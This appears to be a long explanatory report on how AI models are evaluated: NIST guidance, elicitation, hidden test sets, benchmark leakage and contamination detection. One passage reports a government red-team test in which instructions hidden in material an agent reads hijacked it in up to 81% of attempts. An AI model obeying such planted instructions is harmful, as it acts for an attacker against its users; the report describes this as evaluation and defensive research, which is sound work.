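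Evaluators also need to control for randomness, because models usually choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Setting temperature to zero does not remove all variation, partly because the provider's computers process many users' requests together. The network therefore recommends several trials per item, which the evaluator must then combine into a score. If a model solves an item in 30% of attempts, averaging the attempts gives it a score of 0.3 on that item. If the item instead counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the model has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it. Averaging suits tests of how well a model serves a user who will ask once, while counting any success suits tests of what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

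The two remaining test conditions are internet access and safeguards. According to Smith, CAISI treats internet access as particularly consequential because of the risk of solution contamination. CAISI still allowed it on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed, though NIST acknowledges that this also gave them access to later versions of the code. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user will get, while testing with them off measures what someone who had found a way around them could get. The network asks evaluators to record which setting they used and justify the choice.

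### Identical conditions or best elicitation

Testers disagree about whether a fair comparison means treating every model identically or getting the best performance out of each. The network resolves much of this disagreement by recommending that all models be marked the same way, while the conditions under which they produce their answers depend on the question the test is meant to answer.

A company that has already built a customer-service program around one prompt and wants to swap in a cheaper model should test every candidate with that prompt, since how well a model would do with other instructions doesn't matter here. A security agency that wants to know whether a model can break into a network learns little from a test in which the model misunderstands the prompt. It should adjust prompts, tools and settings until the model shows what it can do, which testers call elicitation.

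Applied to four common questions, the principle leads to different tests:

| Question | Prompts and scaffold | Computing budget | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model works best in our existing software? | Same for all, taken from that software | What the buyer will pay for | On |
| Which model should we build new software around? | Tuned for each model, with equal effort | Same cost per task | On |
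| Has this version improved on the last? | Same for both | Same for both | Same for both |
| Could a skilled attacker misuse this model? | Tuned as far as testers can manage | Large, and raised until scores level off | Off, or on while testers try to bypass them |

The second question is the hardest to test fairly. An evaluator who has used one company's models for years will probably write better prompts for them. Spending equal hours tuning the prompts for each model does not fully remove that advantage, but recording the hours lets readers judge it.

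Elicitation can greatly change a result. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After testers developed new attacks for the same agent, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A report based only on the 11% figure would have made the agent look fairly safe.

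This evidence comes from a test of weaknesses, and ordinary abilities may respond less strongly to tuning. It still shows why a low score alone is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The tester also has to show that it seriously tried to elicit that ability.

### Tuning on separate items

Elicitation can also push scores too high. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on the test items and keeps the best one can overfit to the test, just as a developer can by keeping the best of 20 model versions. The network calls failing to use separate data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

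One recommended approach is to divide the items into three sets that do not overlap. The evaluator explores with the first set, of two to five items, reading the model's answers closely to see what goes wrong. The evaluator then compares prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items. The remaining 20% to 30% form the evaluation set, which the evaluator runs once, after settling everything else.

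These proportions can leave a small benchmark with too few items for a precise final score. With 100 items, an evaluator might keep only 25 for the final test. If a model can solve half of all new items, its score would then have a standard error of ten percentage points, compared with five if the evaluator used all 100. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator with 5,000 items could tune on a few hundred. One with 100 might do better to tune on a different benchmark, if it is similar enough, and keep all 100 for the final score.

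Tuning prompts on items separate from the test matters even when the evaluator has no interest in making the model look good. A security agency that overfits its prompts to the test items will overestimate the model's danger, and officials might restrict the model on that basis. A record of every setting the evaluator tried lets others see how much tuning went into the final score.

### What commenters asked NIST to change

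CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so outsiders mainly see those the senders posted themselves. Two of these comments identify substantial gaps.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and neglects whether it succeeds consistently. For example, two agents might each complete 70 of 100 tasks on average. The first always fails the same 30 tasks, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any task on each run. Their scores on a single run would be about the same. Over five runs, however, the first would complete the same 70 tasks every time, while the second would complete only about 17 tasks all five times. A company could give the first agent's 30 failed tasks to its staff, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

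The researchers support this with a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, yet failed when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Most could not tell which tasks they would get wrong. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and they are also promoting their own way of measuring reliability. But their basic objection, that a single average cannot distinguish the two agents in the example, does not depend on their particular metrics.

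The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective and to require several runs of each task. The draft already lists the number of trials as a setting and mentions worst-case behaviour, but they say it treats trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The network's July guide partly addresses their request by recommending several trials per item, but it leaves agents largely out of scope and refers readers to the Princeton study for more.

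The civil-rights groups' objection concerns an earlier step, defining what to measure. They say the most important decisions are made there, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody included it in the objective. NFHA and its co-signers want evaluators in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for disparate treatment, where a system responds differently to identical requests from people of different protected groups, and disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups even if the system treats individual requests alike. They also ask for results broken down by group, new benchmarks for these fields, monitoring after deployment, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

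Their own housing evaluation supports a more practical request for human checks alongside automatic marking. Staff who audited the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The network's advice to read transcripts and compare automatic marks with human ones meets this request. The guide does not meet the central request, because it concentrates on capabilities and excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave.

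The groups also ask NIST to "require" certain tests, but AI 800-2 is voluntary, so a regulator or purchasing agency would have to make them compulsory. NIST could still add discrimination to its examples of worst-case behaviour, which would take little work and encourage evaluators to consider it at the start.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that evaluation results increasingly affect certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, so people without technical training rely on them. The group asked NIST to address evaluation for certification and to treat behavioural safety as a separate field. NIST had invited comments from business and procurement staff who read evaluation reports, but it wrote the practices for the people who run the tests.

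### Building a custom assessment

An evaluator may conclude, as the housing groups did, that no existing benchmark measures what it needs. NIST addressed this case in August 2026 with another draft, NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It describes a four-stage method for developing an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method produces a set of "Events" and "Tools" that test the system and provide data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST intends the method for many kinds of AI, including agents and older statistical systems, and took comments on the draft until 6 October.

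A housing agency could use the framework to combine paired-buyer prompts with a trial in which staff work with the chatbot and review its recommendations. The agency would still have to write good items and decide which differences in how the chatbot treats buyers count as discrimination. It would also have to avoid building its system around its own test. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. Outside developers have probably never seen a custom test, but that advantage lasts only while the agency keeps the items private.

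## Building test sets and keeping them unseen

An agency with a private test has to show its items to every model it examines. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so sending such a model a question also sends the question to its developer. Designs for keeping a test unseen differ in who sees the questions, who sees the answers and whose computers run the model, which largely determine how items can leak.

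| Design | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Where the model runs | Main ways it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private set | Item writers and evaluator | Item writers and evaluator | Evaluator's computers | Careless staff; items too similar to public ones |
| Semi-private set | Also the companies that host the models | Item writers and evaluator | Companies' servers | Companies keep the questions and work out the answers |
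| Sequestered testing | Data owner and evaluator | Data owner and evaluator | Closed environment that holds the data | Earlier copies of the data; hints from repeated scores |
| Public practice items with a hidden twin | Everyone sees the practice items, few see the twin | As for the questions | Either side's computers | Developers train on practice items that closely resemble the twin |
| Questions renewed on a schedule | Everyone, sooner or later | Everyone, sooner or later | Anywhere | Later models train on them; new questions repeat old ones |
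| Items generated from templates | Evaluator, and everyone if the templates are public | A program computes them | Anywhere | Models learn the templates |
| Published items with encryption or a canary string | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them | Anywhere | Decrypted or unmarked copies |

Evaluators often combine several of these designs.

### Private and semi-private sets

Each ARC Prize puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so studying one should not reveal the rule for another.

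The second version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, came out in early 2025. It has public puzzles for practice and two unpublished sets of 120 puzzles each. One of these, the fully private set, decides the final results of a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entrants submit a program that runs on the private puzzles, which the entrants never see. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reserves this set for self-contained models, which do not need to send the puzzles to an outside company, and puts the chance of a leak near zero. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles.

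The leading commercial models cannot enter on those terms, because their developers do not hand over the parameters. ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private set through an API, an interface for sending requests from one program to another. The company receives every puzzle but not the solutions. ARC Prize's testing policy requires each company to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to store the puzzles. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a model could put part of a puzzle on the web by copying it into a search query.

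ARC Prize cannot inspect the companies' servers, so it has to trust them to keep that promise. It expects some leakage and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can train on the public ones, so a model may do better on those. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked.

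Comparing scores on public and hidden test sets is a weak check for leakage because the gap narrows when a model can solve nearly everything in both sets, and because sets of 120 puzzles give noisy scores. Before ARC Prize accepts an outside team's result on ARC-AGI-2, the team's public and semi-private scores must be within three percentage points of each other. If each set were a random draw, a system that could solve half of all such puzzles would fail this requirement nearly two-thirds of the time without any leak. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty with the help of more than 400 human testers, which should reduce the noise, though its published tolerance does not show by how much.

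A hidden set can also become less useful without leaking. ARC Prize stores its grids as digits, each standing for a colour. During a test in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, matching ARC's colour code, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. The public puzzles alone could account for that. They worry that the private puzzles are so similar to the public ones that heavy training on public material helps a model on both. They could not measure the effect or tell whether Google intended it.

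DualChem, the chemistry test from Scale AI and the US centre, shows how a private test set can become semi-private. Scale says that it kept the questions from developers, and FedScoop's report mentions no public sample. But unless Scale ran every model it tested on computers that it controlled, the companies hosting the other models received the questions. They would not have the experts' answers, but they could hire chemists to answer the questions.

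Scale has a second reason to keep questions on this subject secret, even after they stop working as a test, because they might help someone do harm. Because Scale also sells training data, buyers of its test results would need to know how it separates the staff who write test questions from the staff who write training examples.

### Bringing the model to the data

In the 1987 speech tests, NIST sent recordings to the contractors a few days before they needed them. Its newest programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July (NIST, 2026), instead keeps the data in a closed environment, and developers bring their models to it.

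AITE has two tracks. A data provider contributes a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, then learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on data it has not seen. A hospital with unpublished scans, for example, could find out which model reads them best without sending the scans to any developer. NIST tests the submitted models in order of arrival, as capacity allows.

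NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases. In the first, it will accept a very limited number of outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. In the second, it will accept a few more and widen the range of tasks, and in the third it will accept large numbers. In the fourth, it will continue that growth and adjust the programme to new needs. NIST eventually aims for hundreds of tests. It has set no dates for the phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many people take part.

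The programme started with three tests of vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the details:

- In the quantum test, the model looks at a measurement from a device that traps single electrons and estimates the probability that the image shows one trap, two or none. There are 641 trials.
- In the genome test, the model sees an image of a small stretch of DNA data and decides whether all the genetic variants that software has listed there are correct. There are 10,000 trials.
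- In the public-safety test, the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 trials.

On 14 August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model, so it did not yet offer a ranking. The model, listed as "Example Model 1", is an open-source model from autumn 2025. Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57). This rate combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong lists and rejecting correct ones. If it is their plain average, as the metric's name suggests, a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.5. The example model did worse than that, so the test leaves plenty of room for better models.

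NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The program's main uncertainty is whether leading developers will take part. A company with a closed model would have to trust that promise, and NIST will publish the scores under the model's name, including bad ones. The only model on the August list was open source, so it did not test the promise.

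A sequestered test can still leak. NIST relies on the data provider's word that a dataset is inaccessible to others, and a copy might already be on a collaborator's website. Developers also learn a little about the test from their score each time they submit a new version. With so few tests, a good result is weak evidence of performance on other tasks, and NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data.

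### Practice items with a hidden twin

Developers have a fair reason to want sample questions. Without them, a model may lose marks because the format is unfamiliar. Evaluators can publish one set for practice and keep a similar set private for the official score.

MLCommons used this design for AILuminate. The first version had 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons posted a public sample of 1,200 prompts. Other AI models judge whether each reply is acceptable, and the system gets a grade from "poor" to "excellent" based on how its rate of unacceptable replies compares with that of reference systems.

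Although a safety test like AILuminate has no answer key, leaked prompts can still undermine it. A developer that knows a hidden prompt can train its model to refuse that exact request, but the model might still comply when a user words it differently. When someone tests a model on its developer's own servers, the developer receives the hidden prompts, so AILuminate's hidden half has the same weakness as ARC Prize's semi-private set.

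The practice and hidden sets also have to be equally hard. Suppose a model scores 80% on practice items and 70% on hidden ones. The gap suggests that the developer overfit to the practice items if the two sets are equally hard, but if the hidden items are harder, that alone may explain it. ARC Prize ran into this problem with its first benchmark, where the public evaluation puzzles were easier than the private ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* listed possible reasons for the score gap, including small samples, contamination, overfitting and uneven difficulty, but the cause could not be determined. The simplest precaution is to write all the items first and then divide them at random.

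### Questions renewed on a schedule

An evaluator can keep adding new questions instead of guarding old ones. LiveCodeBench, which researchers from Berkeley, MIT and Cornell started in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records each one's release date. A tester can then score a model only on problems released after the model's training cutoff. LiveBench, which began the same year, takes questions from recent competitions, scientific papers and news articles, replaces them regularly, and delays releasing the newest ones.

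This design works without secrecy, provided the date when a model's training ended is accurate. Developers may publish an end date for the main stage of training and then train the model further on newer material. New contest problems can also repeat old ones, because problem writers draw on many of the same ideas.

Each renewal also leaves fewer usable items. Suppose contests yield 40 suitable problems a month and a model's training data ended three months before the test. The tester has 120 problems, and if the model can solve 60% of such problems, its score has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Using older problems would reduce the error but bring back the risk of contamination. Models evaluated six months apart will have been tested on different questions, so a higher score for the newer one may only mean that the recent contests were easier.

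Renewing a benchmark means collecting new questions for as long as people use it, and they may move on anyway. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with several benchmarks that were never renewed.

### Items generated from templates

Generating new test items with a program costs far less than paying people to write them. In 2024 researchers at Apple took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. "Ana buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9" might become "Omar buys 7 boxes of 15 pens and gives away 22", and the program calculates the new answer. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly relied on having seen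 the originals.

Changing the numbers in a template prevents a model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still use a memorised method for that template. If a benchmark has 50 templates and a model has memorised methods for ten of them, it has an advantage on 20% of the items, however many versions the program produces. For the same reason, 5,000 items from 50 templates are much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent questions. Templates also suit arithmetic and simple programming better than tasks such as diagnosing a patient, where changing one detail can change the right answer in ways that a program cannot work out.

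### Published items with encryption or a canary string

Many researchers publish their benchmarks in full so that others can repeat the results and find mistakes, but they can still make accidental contamination less likely. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, came out in 2023 as a password-protected file with the password posted alongside it. A person can open the file in seconds, but the programs that gather training text from the web usually can't, because they don't follow instructions to unlock files.

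Canary strings, which testers use to detect contamination, can also help prevent it. A developer can search its training data for the string that marks a benchmark's files and delete any file that contains it.

Both methods protect against accidental leaks and depend on other people's cooperation. A developer that wants the questions can unlock the file or ignore the string. A student who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave out the string, and the developer's filter will miss that copy. An agent with internet access can also find the file and its password during a test.

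### FrontierMath and its owner

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The problems typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days to solve, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Most readers would have assumed that no AI developer had seen the problems.

OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had both the questions and the solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but did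 not explain who could see the problems until January 2025, after public criticism. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that the sponsor was an AI company, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that.

In a discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the web forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. But OpenAI had about 250 questions and solutions, so it could still overfit to the test by choosing among versions of a model by their scores on it. Rival companies could not, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. That made FrontierMath a poor basis for comparing OpenAI's models with theirs, whatever OpenAI did.

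Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout. Besiroglu described the holdout as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch later clarified that OpenAI would receive the questions and not the solutions. OpenAI could therefore still have hired mathematicians to solve the problems.

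The holdout also has only fifty problems, so it could expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but probably not one with a modest advantage. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer holds and 15% on the holdout, the ten-point gap would be only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

### How secrecy hid FrontierMath's errors

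The benchmark later grew to 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that by July 2025 Epoch had published 12 of them and kept 338 private. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch thought most of the flags were right.

Epoch AI finished a human review of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 and released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, 12 of them public.

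Errors on this scale can distort scores as much as leakage does, usually lowering them instead of raising them. If the answer key were wrong on all 147 problems, a perfect mathematician would score 58%. A model that improved from solving half of the sound problems to solving all of them would gain only 29 points. Some errors were probably less serious than a wrong key, and Epoch gives no breakdown by type, so nobody can correct every old score from these totals.

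The errors went unannounced for about 18 months, partly because of how Epoch protected the problems. Users of a public benchmark can check answers that look wrong and complain, but FrontierMath users could check only 12 problems. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to share the questions and answers for the 300 commissioned problems, so it could not simply send them to outside mathematicians. The errors were also harder to notice while models failed almost every problem, because a wrong answer from a model gave Epoch no reason to doubt the answer key. As models became strong, their disagreements with the key became a reason to recheck it.

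Before using a test, an evaluator can reduce errors in it by paying a second expert to solve every item without seeing the first expert's answer. AI review is cheaper, but using a company's hosted model sends that company both the questions and the answers, which is a worse exposure than an ordinary test run, where it receives only the questions.

Epoch has since built benchmarks that have no answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests whether models can settle 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, settled two (3%). The questions are public, but there is no answer key for a model to memorise or an author to get wrong. However, a mathematician may publish a solution at any time, and the test is too hard to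 separate ordinary models. It is also expensive, with a budget of $300 a problem, or up to $20,400 for each system.

A second Epoch AI project, the *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, uses programs to check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for access to these programs and promises to offer it to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive access. This avoids the arrangement that caused the trouble with OpenAI.

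### Testing without exchanging the model or the items

An evaluator who tests a model over an API must trust the developer with the questions. Sequestered testing avoids this, but the developer must then trust the evaluator with the model. Secure hardware and cryptography can reduce the trust either side needs.

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of their memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. A test on such a machine would go like this:

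1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a short program that loads the model, gives it the items, marks the replies and releases only the final score. Both sides read the code.
2. The processor starts the program and issues a signed certificate that identifies exactly which code is running.
3. Each side checks the certificate. The developer then sends the model's parameters, and the evaluator sends the items and answers, encrypted so that only the sealed program can unlock them.
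4. The program runs the test, reports the score and erases everything else.

Both sides still have to trust the company that made the processor, and researchers have extracted secrets from sealed memory through physical attacks on the hardware. The developer could also load a different model from the one it sells. The program can guard against this by publishing a fingerprint of the parameters, a short code calculated from them that would change if anyone altered the model. An inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale.

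Releasing only a score also makes mistakes in the test hard to find. The evaluator never reads the model's answers, so nobody would notice if a strong model kept disagreeing with the answer key on the same 40 items. The evaluator and the developer could agree to release a small random sample of transcripts, though this would expose those items and some of the model's reasoning.

Cryptography removes the need to trust a particular chip. In one approach, the two sides split each secret number into random-looking parts and hold one part each. An evaluator can hide the number 12, for example, by splitting it into 5 and 7. If both sides multiply their part by 3, they get 15 and 21, which add up to 36, or 3 times 12. Neither part alone reveals the original number. A language model's parameters are secret too, so the two sides must also multiply secret numbers by each other. Each of these multiplications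 requires extra messages between them, and a model does billions of them for each token it writes. A 2023 paper on PUMA, a system of this kind, reported that a fairly small model needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. For now, this approach suits very short tests of small models.

CAISI began to study such methods in March 2026, when it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that different organisations hold. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the agreement covers ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial, data protection or national security reasons. The work will use OpenMined's PySyft software. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined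 to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that researchers can use PySyft to analyse data without seeing or copying it. The researcher sends code to the data's owner, who reviews it, runs it and returns the result.

This protects the owner's data well, but a person must notice if the submitted code would reveal too much. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice, for instance on measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. The announcement does not name any model that CAISI will test this way or commit any company to taking part.

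### A plan for 1,000 items

Suppose an agency has paid experts to write 1,000 items about finding faults in computer networks and wants to use them for five years. It will test some models over their developers' APIs and others on its own computers. It might divide the items like this:

| Use | Items in year one | Items in year five |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 | 500 |
| In use over APIs | 300 | 300 |
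| Waiting to replace retired items | 400 | 0 |
| Sealed, for models on the agency's own computers | 200 | 200 |

Before dividing the items into groups, the agency has a second expert solve every one. If the error rate were as high as FrontierMath's, 420 of the 1,000 items would need repair or removal, and finding that out before any model has taken the test takes much less work. The agency then assigns items to the groups at random within each topic, so the groups should be about equally hard.

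The 100 published items show developers the format and let outsiders criticise the questions. Publishing more at the start would help critics but leave the agency fewer unseen items for scoring.

The 300 items in use over APIs give a usable but imprecise score. For a model that can solve 60% of such items, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Using 500 items would narrow that to about 4.3 points but leave only 200 replacements, enough for two annual changes.

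Each year the agency retires the 100 API items that have been in use longest and replaces them with 100 from the waiting group. As a result, no company has an item for more than three years before the agency stops scoring models on it. Two-thirds of the items carry over each year, so the agency can compare new models with old ones on those items. If an item turns up on a website, the agency should retire it at once and recalculate the affected scores.

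The agency publishes retired items with their answers because outsiders may find mistakes that its reviewers missed, and it can then correct the old scores. It should show items that describe a practical attack only to vetted reviewers.

The 200 sealed items never go to a company's servers. The agency runs them only on open-weight models and on models whose developers agree to a closed test, and compares each model's sealed score with its API score. For a model that can solve 60% of new items, the two scores have to differ by almost nine points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. By the formula for memorised items, a model would have to know the answers to more than a fifth of the API items to gain that much. The sealed set can therefore detect a large leak, but the agency needs other evidence to detect a small one.

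## Checking whether a model was trained on the test

An agency with sealed items can detect a large leak by comparing two scores. To detect a smaller one, or check a benchmark that has always been public, it has to look for traces of the test in the training data, in the probabilities the model calculates or in its answers. A developer can use all the methods below on its own model. Outsiders can calculate probabilities for an open-weight model, but for many closed models they can see only the answers.

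| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search for shared runs of words | Training data | Reworded or translated items |
| Canary test | Probabilities, or the model's completion of the string | Copies without the marker |
| Membership inference | Probability of each token | Most of the items in the training data |
| Ordering test | Probability of long passages | Items copied singly or in another order |
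| Completion prompts | Answers | Items the model learned from but cannot recite |
| Old items against new ones | Answers, and new items of equal difficulty | Small gains, especially in strong models |

### Searching the training data

Developers look for runs of words, known as n-grams, that appear in both the benchmark and the training text, because a search for whole items would miss a copy with one changed word. A program checks whether each run of, say, 13 consecutive words in the benchmark also occurs in the training text. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers commonly delete training text that overlaps too much with a benchmark.

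This search misses reworded copies. For example, a test might include this invented item: "A baker packs 12 rolls in each box and sells 7 boxes before noon. How many rolls has she sold?" A website might carry another version: "By midday a bakery had sold seven cartons, each holding a dozen rolls. What was the total?" The answer and the method are the same, but the two versions share no two consecutive words. A French translation of the original would share only the numbers.

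Matching shorter runs of words catches more lightly reworded copies but causes more false alarms, since a phrase like "how many rolls has she" could appear in any exercise book. Long runs can cause false alarms too. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen those passages but not necessarily the questions. Some developers also compare meaning, using a program that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. This catches some rewording, but someone has to choose how similar two passages must be to count as a match, and two unrelated problems about rolls in boxes may look alike.

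Finding test questions in a model's training data is only weak evidence that its score is too high. The developers of the Llemma mathematics models published their training data and reported that it contained a very small number of problems from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested those models on new problems of the same kind and found that their GSM8K scores were hardly inflated.

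Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they have to trust the developer's own check. That check may cover only a few benchmarks, and Oren and colleagues point out that it can fail because of software bugs.

### Looking for the canary string

A tester without the training data can use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. For any text, the tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The total is the text's log probability, which is closer to zero when the model predicted the text better. Training on a text usually raises its log probability.

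Canary strings suit this method because they are random, so a model that has never seen one should find it no more probable than any other random string in the same format. The tester generates, say, 999 such strings and calculates the log probability the model gives to each one and to the real canary. The chance of the canary scoring higher than all 999 by luck is 1 in 1,000. A tester who can see the model's answers but not its probabilities can give it the first half of the canary and ask for the rest. If the missing half has 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the chance of guessing it correctly is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

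A positive canary test proves that the model's training data contained the canary string, but not that it contained the test items, because a paper or forum post might quote the string on its own. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a developer that deletes every file containing the string will pass even if it trained on dozens of unmarked copies of the items.

### Membership inference

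Researchers have also tried to detect whether a particular text, such as a test item, was in a model's training data, which they call membership inference. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) describes the general procedure. The tester calculates a score for the text from the model's probabilities and classes the text as seen if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the average log probability of all the tokens.

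Min-K% Prob, a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Most words in a sentence are fairly predictable, even to a model that was not trained on it. But an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words that the model rates as very improbable, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) explains. For a 50-token item with K set at 20, the tester averages the log probabilities of the ten least likely tokens. If the average is −4.1 and the threshold is −5, the average is above the threshold, so the tester classes the item as seen in training.

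*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the method tends to class unseen text as seen if the text consists of common words. Much school arithmetic is written in such words. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts for this by comparing each token's probability with those of all the alternatives, but closed models like GPT-3 don't provide all of these probabilities.

Min-K% may also flag text as training data because it is old. Its developers tested it on Wikipedia articles, treating those from before 2023 as seen in training and later ones as unseen. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) repeated the test but replaced the seen articles with old articles from a validation set, which developers keep out of training. The method still separated old articles from new ones, so it was probably responding to their age. A tester who compares a 2021 benchmark with items written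 in 2026 could therefore report contamination in a model that was not trained on the benchmark.

Results from this year are still poor. *Gap-K%* (2026) reports results for the same Wikipedia collection, with the threshold set so that 5% of unseen texts trigger a false alarm. Across the settings in its table, Min-K% and Min-K%++ caught between 5% and 38% of the seen texts, compared with 5% for random guessing.

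Suppose a developer trained on 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and a detector flags 20% of seen items and wrongly flags 5% of unseen ones. It flags 60 of the 300 seen items and 35 of the 700 unseen ones. More than a third of the 95 flags are wrong, and the detector misses 240 seen items. The total is more useful than any single flag, since a clean benchmark would produce only about 50 flags. But this comparison assumes the false alarm rate is 5% for these items, and a benchmark full of common words could push it higher.

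### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues found a way to control false alarms without a collection of texts that the model has definitely not seen. A benchmark file lists its items in some order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to favour it over any other, whereas a model that trained on the file may have memorised which item follows which. The tester proceeds as follows:

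1. Join the items in their published order into one long text and calculate its log probability.
2. Shuffle the items at random *m* times and calculate the log probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the published order.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + that count) / (*m* + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, *p* = 1/100 = 0.01, because the formula counts the published order as one of the 100 orders. If four shuffles had scored as high, *p* would be 0.05. For a model that never saw the file, each order is equally likely to score highest, so the published order does so in one test out of 100 on average.

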